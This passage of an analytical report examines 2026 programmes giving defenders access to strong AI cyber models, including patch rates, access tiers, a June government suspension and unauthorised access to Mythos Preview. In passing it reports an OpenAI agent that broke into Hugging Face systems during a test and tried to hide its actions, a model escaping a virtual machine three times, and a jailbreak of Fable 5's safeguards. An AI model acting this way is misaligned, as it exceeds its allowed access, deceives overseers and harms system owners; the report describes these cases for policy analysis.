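By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the reports they had received. This is within the range that Lbath and colleagues found for reports sent in bulk, and well below the range for small, curated efforts. That is not surprising, since nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's reports had no outside review, but many were also recent and the share will rise. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a much smaller German project, run by Cornelißen's own team, that checks each finding and attaches a reproducible proof before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. This result is self-reported and covers only 15 projects, but it also suggests that maintainers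 patch a larger share of reports from small, curated efforts.

### Why companies patched faster

Companies that fixed their own code did so much faster. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in a customer's code and proposes repairs. The customer picks a repository, and the model reads the code, follows data between components and looks for weaknesses an outsider could exploit. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* explains that each finding comes with the model's confidence that it is real, its severity and likely impact, steps to reproduce it and instructions for a patch.

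In the first three weeks of the public test, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. This model was on general sale and was weaker than Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says the patching was fast largely because companies can change their own code at once, while an open-source fix usually has to go through coordinated disclosure and a volunteer maintainer.

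This comparison is good evidence that a stronger model was not what open-source projects lacked most. It is less useful for measuring how much faster companies are, because Anthropic did not state how many companies took part, how serious the flaws were or how many other flaws the scans had found. Repairing a bug in one company's private program also protects far fewer people than repairing one in a shared library.

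### VulnCheck's criticism

The sharpest critic of Glasswing's results is Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, calls the record a staggering failure. It counts 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, and only 15 of those fixes came since September. It also counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Garrity separately traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two of them.

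The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. While a finding is secret, its entry shows little more than a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the full report. Nobody can recover the report from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. The hash does not prove when Anthropic found the bug, because the date beside it comes from the company's own records and may be earlier than the listing.

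On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's breakdown, in which 4,866 entries were reported but not marked fixed, 217 were fixed and 193 were not yet reported. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports, but the two records differ on the number of fixes.

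Cornelißen compared the two counts and concluded that the 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger are among the 629 marked as patched on the dashboard. The dashboard counts a finding as patched as soon as a fix lands after the report. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic reveals an entry's details only when its disclosure period ends, which can be weeks after the fix. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. By November, the ledger had gained 15 fixes and the dashboard 208.

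So 629 is the better count, and the claim of 15 new fixes in two months is wrong. Garrity's broader point still holds, since 629 is only 1.7% of the candidates. Cornelißen points out that neither number includes what partners such as Microsoft or Cisco repaired in their own products. Glasswing's total effect could be much larger than the open-source results, but outsiders can't check it.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate in the ledger is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. A finding that repeats an issue already known elsewhere is listed as withdrawn, along with retracted and re-edited entries. These definitions don't support VulnCheck's view that the duplicates are a sign that other people found and fixed the bugs while Anthropic's reports waited. The duplicates still count against Anthropic, because it had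 already sent many of them to maintainers, who had to read about the same bug twice. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. In November, after it removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the count was 3,225.

Other people sometimes find the same bug first. Garrity identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In November, an unreleased Anthropic model and Google both found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, the code many server makers use as the basis for the firmware that starts their machines. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reports that fixes may take months.

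The CVE count is a poor measure of Glasswing's value. As with OSS-Fuzz, many fixes never get a CVE. The dashboard lists 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub but only 230 CVEs. A count also gives every flaw the same weight. One of the 230 was a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. Maintainers have patched it.

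The finding that attackers used only two of the 442 flaws is harder to interpret. The flaws may be of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suggests, or defenders may have found them first and fixed them in time. We can't tell which from the count alone. One of the two was a critical flaw that let anyone read the database of a site running the publishing software Ghost without logging in.

VulnCheck's criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. Among findings that had both ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5% as serious (high or critical) and maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% (51.3/91.5) of Claude's serious ratings. In May, the outside firms had confirmed 62% of the serious ratings they checked. Anthropic acknowledges that its scanner can overstate severity. This is a problem for maintainers with long queues, who use severity to decide which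 reports to read first.

Both sides have a commercial interest. VulnCheck's September article ends with an advertisement for its own data, and Anthropic both compiles the dashboard and sells the models behind it. Anthropic had not replied to the magazine's questions when Poireault's article appeared.

### Mythos results without access to the model

In August Anthropic began to provide the model's results without direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. A user who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so.

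From 21 August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could run Claude Security scans with Mythos 5 on code they own. The model returns a list of findings, each with a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. The customer then works on patches with the models it already has, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way. A hospital's security team could then use the model through a tool it already runs, without being able to ask it for an exploit.

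This lets far more organisations benefit from the strongest model than selected access did. Its safety depends on scans staying within code the customer actually owns. A detailed finding in a copy of a popular library would be as useful to an attacker as to the library's maintainer, even if the tool never wrote an exploit.

Anthropic also announced the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits for its models to organisations that patch flaws in widely used open-source projects, automate scanning and patching in ways that others can copy, or redesign software to resist whole classes of attack. The fund starts with a few large pilot grants. The credits pay for computing, but maintainers mostly lack time, so the fund will help most if grant holders use the models to do work that maintainers now do by hand. Of Anthropic's support, only the $4 million in donations could pay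 people directly.

### The OSS Scanner

By October Anthropic had accepted that people could not check its findings fast enough. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that its researchers had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. On 8 October the company launched the OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings without human review to projects whose maintainers have signed up.

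A project that joins gets a first scan and a bundle of reports by email, then further scans for new flaws and ones missed earlier. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to distrust, how to rate severity and what kind of patch they want, much as Apache's projects did with their threat models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, notes that unreviewed findings carry no 90-day deadline. If Anthropic later confirms one through its normal process, the 90 days may start then. Projects can pause the reports or leave at any time.

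To test an early version, professional testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical across 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to report, 11 to be real bugs that were already known or repeated other findings, and one invalid. So 88% were useful to a maintainer, but 99% would count as real under the dashboard's rule, which includes duplicates. The dashboard's 94.2% may therefore also overstate the share useful to maintainers, and it covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms have reviewed.

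Maintainers' reactions vary. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports the OpenSSL library, told Pogorelec that reports from Anthropic, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately. The maintainers of curl rejected more than half of the Anthropic reports they had assessed by early November.

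The scanner accepts projects by roughly the same standard as OSS-Fuzz, which favours established projects that matter to infrastructure or users' security. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) adds that the service suits projects that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This avoids swamping volunteers, but it gives the least help to projects whose maintainers have the least spare time. Those projects still rely mainly on Anthropic's slower process with human review.

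On the day of the launch, Anthropic (2026) wrote that although its partners had found many flaws, "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It also announced a programme that supplies models and on-site engineers to the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

### Who can use the model now

After a brief suspension in June on the US government's orders, selected access widened again on 6 October, when Anthropic merged its two programmes for defenders. Glasswing had given Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program had given vetted security professionals Anthropic's other models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and future models. Previously, only some vetted organisations in the United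 States could use Mythos 5.1.

At each higher tier, the safeguards block fewer requests but the checks on identity and security are stricter. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), the lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as monitoring networks, responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software, and individual researchers can apply. Organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission need Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. The third tier is called Specialized Access. All participants must let Anthropic retain their data. By 15 December 2026, users with Defense Access must also switch to a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys (the codes that let a program use the model).

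Everyone else gets the Fable models, which are built on the same technology but block most security work. The first, Fable 5, came out in June. Linford (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all paying users in November and kept the less restricted Mythos 5.2 for vetted groups. A company that has not passed the vetting can use Fable 5.2 to write software, but it needs an Enterprise plan and Claude Security to search its own code with a Mythos model.

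## Trusted Access for Cyber: strong models given to thousands of verified defenders

OpenAI also vets people before giving them its least restricted security models, but it has tried to admit as many as possible. It started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing, and the programme is now part of a larger effort called Daybreak. By September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it. Glasswing had about 200 organisations after its June expansion. OpenAI's approach is closer to distributed defence because each participant decides what to search and has to arrange its own repairs.

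The programme exists because safeguards against attackers also hinder defenders. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and uses automated classifiers to flag suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a developer who wants to repair the code or from someone who wants to attack its users. The wording is the same either way, so OpenAI decided to check who was asking.

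### What each tier unlocks

In April OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Since 10 August the programme has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue, meant for most defenders, gives access to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen requests, though the model itself can still refuse. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, to teams that hunt for unknown flaws, build exploits to prove them, or attack systems with the owner's permission.

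OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often each version answers advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login.

| Access | Model | Safeguards | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | GPT-5.6 Sol | Guardrails on | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | Guardrails off, model may refuse | 2.0% |
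| Daybreak Red, older model | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Trained to refuse less | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red, newer model | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Trained to refuse still less | 95.0% |

The test measures whether a model complies with a request, not whether its answer is correct. Blue adds almost nothing on these requests, but they are the extreme end of security work, so the test is a poor guide to how much Blue helps with ordinary jobs such as reviewing code or investigating a break-in. One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a Mac program that gets past the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber provided it. A thief could use such a program to take over someone's accounts, and a tester could use it to check whether a company would notice the theft.

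GPT-5.6-Cyber is not clearly more skilled than the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was better at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark, but Sol did better on a harder one at the standard length. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. So the tiers mostly determine which requests the model refuses. Much of the ability is already in the public model behind its safeguards, and an attacker who got around those would not need to pass any vetting.

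### How OpenAI vets users, and why it admits so many

OpenAI checks individuals' identities, largely automatically. Since 1 September it has required individual accounts to use a hardware security key, a small device that must be present at login. It asks organisations to identify themselves, name a contact, describe how they plan to use the access and accept extra contract terms. Participants still may not steal data, deploy malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI monitors use, and it may limit the most permissive models for customers who want it to keep none of their data, because it could see little of what they were doing.

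OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, argues that many defenders need access now because existing models already help attackers. OpenAI also thinks that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and prefers clear criteria that it can apply automatically. Glasswing selected applicants by how many people an attack on them could harm, but OpenAI mainly checks whether an applicant is a genuine defender, so a small firm can qualify on the same terms as a large one.

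Governments can get access more easily. By June OpenAI had partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. Under an agreement described in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body in the United States will be approved for Blue at half the usual price. They must still request Red separately and pay full price for it.

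### Flaws found and fixed

OpenAI's announcements do not include a count of the flaws that vetted users have found or fixed. This is a serious gap because the case for wide access depends on what those users do with it. OpenAI does publish figures for some related work.

The largest figures come from Codex Security, a product that scans customers' code and proposes patches. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), it had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. The software's count may include findings that disappeared because somebody rewrote the code for another reason. By April, OpenAI had counted just over 3,000 fixed flaws of critical or high severity, so serious flaws are probably a small part of the total. Like Claude Security's early results, these figures mostly describe owners repairing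 their own code.

OpenAI's researchers also search shared software for flaws themselves, which is concentrated defence. With GPT-5.6-Cyber they found two flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape one of the engine's protective barriers. Google fixed the flaw that OpenAI describes in detail. They also found over 400 flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system that could give an attacker higher privileges. In August OpenAI was still working on disclosing and repairing these.

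Patch the Planet, which OpenAI started in June with the security firm Trail of Bits, shows the later steps more clearly. After the maintainers of an open-source project explain what they want examined, an engineer spends a week searching the code with OpenAI's models, triaging the findings and writing patches. Trail of Bits' live counter lists 72 codebases under review, 2,055 issues reported and 679 patches written, of which maintainers have merged 472.

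Maintainers have therefore merged fixes for 23% of the issues, compared with 12% of Anthropic's reports by November. The comparison is rough, because these projects chose to take part and the two programmes may count minor bugs differently. Maintainers merged 70% of the patches written, and the other 207 were still open. But two-thirds of the issues (1,376) had no patch. Writing fixes remained slow even with paid engineers and strong models. Maintainers are also short of time, and one who praised the findings as accurate expected to take a while to get through them all.

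### Differential access

Policy researchers set out the idea behind such programmes, "differential access", in June 2025. They argued that developers should shape access to AI with strong hacking skills so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. They described three approaches. Under "promote access", the developer makes a model widely available, perhaps with open weights, and may subsidise defenders who would not otherwise use it. Under "manage access", it verifies users, gives them capabilities that fit their work and monitors them. Under "deny by default", only a few thoroughly vetted users get the model. In the extreme case, the developer or a government keeps the model and runs it on other people's behalf.

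To choose among them, the developer first estimates what the model can do for attackers and for defenders, including what others might build on top of it. It then sets a specific goal, such as fixing flaws in popular open-source libraries. Next it rates possible users on how safely they can handle the model and how much other people depend on them. Users need a higher score to get access to a stronger model.

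A tool that spots wrong settings might go to everyone, while a model that can break into company networks might go only to security firms and major software suppliers. A small water utility is a hard case, because thousands of people depend on it but it may not be able to handle a dangerous model safely. The developer could instead offer the utility a service, such as having specialists use the model to test its defences.

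OpenAI mixes these approaches by managing access to Blue and Red and promoting it for some groups with subsidies. Glasswing was close to "deny by default" when it began. The 2025 proposal also says that a developer may do better to promote access once open models match its own, because restrictions would then keep the capability from defenders but not from attackers.

### Whether small defenders benefit

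The R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, objects that tiers leave out smaller defenders. Rating users by their ability to handle a model excludes these defenders almost by design. Even to join OpenAI's broader programme, defenders have to know it exists, apply, and show that their work is authorised. A rural hospital's two-person IT team is less likely to do that than a bank's security department. Defenders outside these programmes also face the models' ordinary safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

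OpenAI's best reply is that small defenders don't need to apply for the most sensitive tier, and sometimes don't need to apply at all. Blue covers most of what a small team does. Security companies have put OpenAI's models into more than 35 products and services, so their customers can benefit without direct access. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, ten times the value of the free model use Anthropic had offered through Glasswing. Water and power companies, local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers have priority.

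The programme is substantial but still small compared with the number of organisations it is meant to reach. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports US public-sector defenders, alone serves thousands of organisations, about as many as OpenAI had approved across all sectors. OpenAI wants defenders to use up the $1 billion within six months, or about $5.5 million a day. Organisations with few security staff may struggle to use it that quickly.

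Writers at Lawfare, a website on law and national security, and at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) make a similar objection, arguing that access achieves little without staff, tools and a way to fix what the model finds. Glasswing and Patch the Planet support this argument, since both programmes found flaws far faster than people fixed them. A utility may be worse off than an open-source project. If a vendor owns its control software, the utility can report a flaw but has to wait for the vendor's patch.

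OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in September that access is useful only with training and support, and it is paying for a pilot that offers both to public bodies and water systems. The best reply to Lawfare and CSIS is that the models can do some of the missing work. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help. It reports that teams reviewed code and settings, wrote patches and confirmed fixes while water service continued. OpenAI doesn't say how many utilities took part or how much they fixed, so this is at best an encouraging anecdote. But owners can often correct wrong settings without waiting for anyone, and a central operator can't easily search for them.

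### The case for caution

The strongest reason to admit fewer people is that the skills that help defenders also help attackers. An identity check can't rule out a dishonest employee or a stolen account. One compromised account is enough to give an attacker access to the model, so each new user slightly raises the risk. If, for illustration, thieves stole one account in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 10% with 100 accounts and over 99% with 5,000.

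The case for wide access is reasonable here because OpenAI can monitor an account and close it, which it couldn't do if someone stole the model itself. Hardware keys should also make account thefts rarer. The harm from misuse depends on how quickly OpenAI notices it, and its announcements include no figures on that.

A model with fewer safeguards can also do harm without a malicious user. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's own agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July and tried to hide its actions. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. OpenAI advises users to run security agents in isolated environments and to test the boundaries regularly. This advice is good but hard for a small team to follow. When Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape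 from a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used to confine agents, the model broke out three times. The third time, it found three previously unknown flaws by itself and combined them into a working exploit.

People who favour wide access reply that attackers don't need the best models. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says that mid-tier systems already give attackers a meaningful advantage. If so, holding back stronger models mainly handicaps defenders. But the argument weakens if the restricted models are much better than anything attackers can get, so it matters how large that gap is and how quickly it closes.

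### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI calls the time before advanced attack tools become widespread a "defender's window", and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still described the window as open in October. The best public measurements of the window come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

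Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. GPT-5.5, released the same month, finished in two of ten. Anthropic therefore led its closest competitor on this test by a matter of weeks. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had finished it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

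An open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that it finished one attempt in ten. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and published its weights later.

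One success in ten is weak evidence that the two were equal, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time would still manage one or none in ten attempts about 15% of the time. Other results show a clearer gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models of the summer. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. When the institutes gave it 41 known flaws in V8, it never built an exploit that could run an attacker's code, while the best models did so for 20 on average.

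The simulated network is also easier to attack than many real ones because no staff defend it, the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and AISI designed it with a route that completes the attack. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it a way in. Many of the organisations with the least access to strong defensive tools have systems like these.

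AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on a wider set of tests. GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would soon match the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM 5.3 matched that jump in August, at least on browser flaws. Four months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the recent lead, though it probably varies considerably between tasks.

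Open weights are also the widest form of distribution, with no application or access tiers. A hospital or defence contractor can run the model on its own machines without sending code to anyone, and the developer can't withdraw it later. The cost is also low. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers get the same benefits, and nobody can monitor them or close their accounts. The safeguards in Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting exploits in the tests.

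A four-month lead helps more when vendors release fixes quickly. Suppose a vetted defender finds a flaw on the first day of a 120-day lead. If the vendor needs 100 days to release a fix, roughly the Zero Day Initiative's median, users have 20 days to install it before attackers get a comparable model. With the 30-day installation half-life used earlier, 63% of machines are still vulnerable at that point. If the vendor needs only 26 days, the slow end of the range for Chrome, 11% are. If the defender instead finds the flaw halfway through the lead, 46% of machines are still vulnerable when the lead ends with the faster vendor, and the slower vendor has not yet released a fix.

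## When selected access failed: the June 2026 suspension and security breaches

Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber depend on a few companies that host the models. Defenders need those companies to keep the models running and keep attackers away from them. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks. Outsiders also got past Anthropic's controls twice, in April and in October.

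### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, the company received a US government directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable 5 a test message every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

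The legal basis was export control, which allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. The rules also count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export", which is why the order covered Anthropic's employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew the licence requirement in a post that cited a review of "diversion risks", quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The research firm Gartner, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), said no government had before blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

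The letter gave no specific reason. Officials told Anthropic they knew of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced this to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic repeated the work, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, at least eight, could produce the same demonstration.

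### The government's case

The government feared that hostile actors could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the abilities they block, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. There is a reasonable argument for acting on that fear. In April, Anthropic had considered a model of this class too dangerous for general release, and by June it was relying on filters to keep the same kind of ability from hundreds of millions of people. The government could also restore access later, whereas the harm from an attack is often permanent. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

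The suspension led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and to promise the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily people could find and use it.

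On that scale, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, and this is the main weakness in the government's case. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it reports that the Commerce Department's testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government seems to have acted before establishing what the jailbreak gave an attacker. A ban by nationality also fits the problem badly, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well. The order also took Mythos 5 from vetted defenders, who had no safeguards of that strength to bypass.

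Critics suspected that the order was part of a feud between the government and Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* took this view and doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials. The feud may have played a part, but it can't explain everything, because two weeks later the government also pressed OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of vetted organisations.

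The episode may also discourage testing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models improve, so that they can help developers find jailbreaks. If one partner's report can lead to a worldwide shutdown, developers have a reason to give testers less access. Anthropic instead opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

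### What defenders lost

Glasswing partners had used Mythos 5 for only three days when they lost access. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to supply it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, so the shortest wait was two weeks. Other partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting when the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

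Foreign defenders probably waited longest for the less restricted model. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models. Until October, only vetted organisations in the United States could use the later Mythos 5.1. A European power company with a capable security team could therefore lose access because of a decision its government had no say in.

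Partners had good substitutes, however. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so partners could presumably return to Mythos Preview. Willison's error message recommended Opus 4.8. OpenAI's models were also available, and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive backup for some uses.

Neither Anthropic nor the press coverage described an attack that succeeded, or a flaw that stayed open, because of the suspension. This is weak evidence that the suspension did no harm, since nobody can list the flaws that an unavailable model would have found. But the loss to open-source projects was probably small. In late May, Anthropic's outside reviewers already had about 21,000 candidate findings waiting, enough for two years at their later pace. Even if all scanning had stopped for 19 days, the queue would have been only about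 1,700 candidates shorter, based on the average rate of new candidates between May and November.

Companies that can fix their own code quickly may have lost more. If defenders have a four-month lead over attackers, a 19-day stop uses up about a sixth of it while rival developers keep working. Some of the loss also continued after the suspension, because the new filter more often blocks harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Defenders without vetted access therefore get somewhat less help from Fable 5 than they did at its launch.

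### Who approves the users

The order of 12 June was separate from the executive order on AI that President Trump had signed ten days earlier. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, the earlier order set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also called for a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have made such a scheme compulsory without an existing statutory power or a new law. Export control was an existing power that the administration could try to use. The government withdrew the controls before the end of the month, so it is unclear whether a court would have upheld this use of them.

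Officials also seem to have gained influence over who may use restricted models. In July, CNBC cited anonymous sources who said the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit government approval (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". The sources' account fits the events of June better, since Anthropic had needed approval for its first group of US users and the government had vetted the first users of GPT-5.6.

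Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Officials had reportedly finished the framework in early August, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner wrote in Lawfare in October that it was still secret, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A software supplier that wants to join a restricted programme therefore can't tell whether it meets the government's conditions, or plan around them.

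One argument for letting a government decide is that an elected government could check the companies' power to choose which defenders get the best tools. But secret criteria give the public little basis for holding that government accountable. Anthropic itself wants the state to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports, did not want government vetting to become the long-term default.

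Wider access to a single hosted model would not have prevented the June failure. All of Fable 5's many users lost it in one evening. Its wide release may also be why the selected users lost Mythos 5, because the jailbreak affected Fable 5 but the order covered both models. Having several suppliers helped more, since OpenAI's existing models kept working. That protection is limited, because the largest American developers are subject to the same government.

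Open-weight models do protect against this kind of failure because developers lose control of them once they publish the weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. But this also means developers can't repair copies that others have already downloaded. If Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak that really did help attackers, Anthropic could have repaired its hosted model within days, but not copies on other people's machines. A sensible compromise for defenders is to use the strongest hosted model and keep an open one as a back-up.

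### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Restricted access had already failed in a different way on 7 April, when a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) summarises Bloomberg's original report, which a source supported with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later.

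Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the supplier. The live demonstration makes the basic story credible, but the claim that the group did not use the model for cyberattacks is harder to check because it comes from an unnamed source.

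*Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, describes the group's techniques as ordinary and well known, and treats the case as a familiar problem with suppliers and contractors. Anthropic had chosen few organisations, but many more people could reach the model. At the illustrative theft rate used earlier for OpenAI's accounts, 50 organisations with 20 users each would have a 63% chance of at least one stolen account in a year.

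Wider distribution would have raised that chance further, though not in proportion, because it was already high. Selecting only a few users should make up for this because they are easier to monitor, but here the group kept its access for at least two weeks. A guarded public version might have reduced the temptation for the group's members, who appear to have been curious about an unreleased model, but it would not have deterred a criminal who wanted the unguarded one.

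### The Cathedral intrusion

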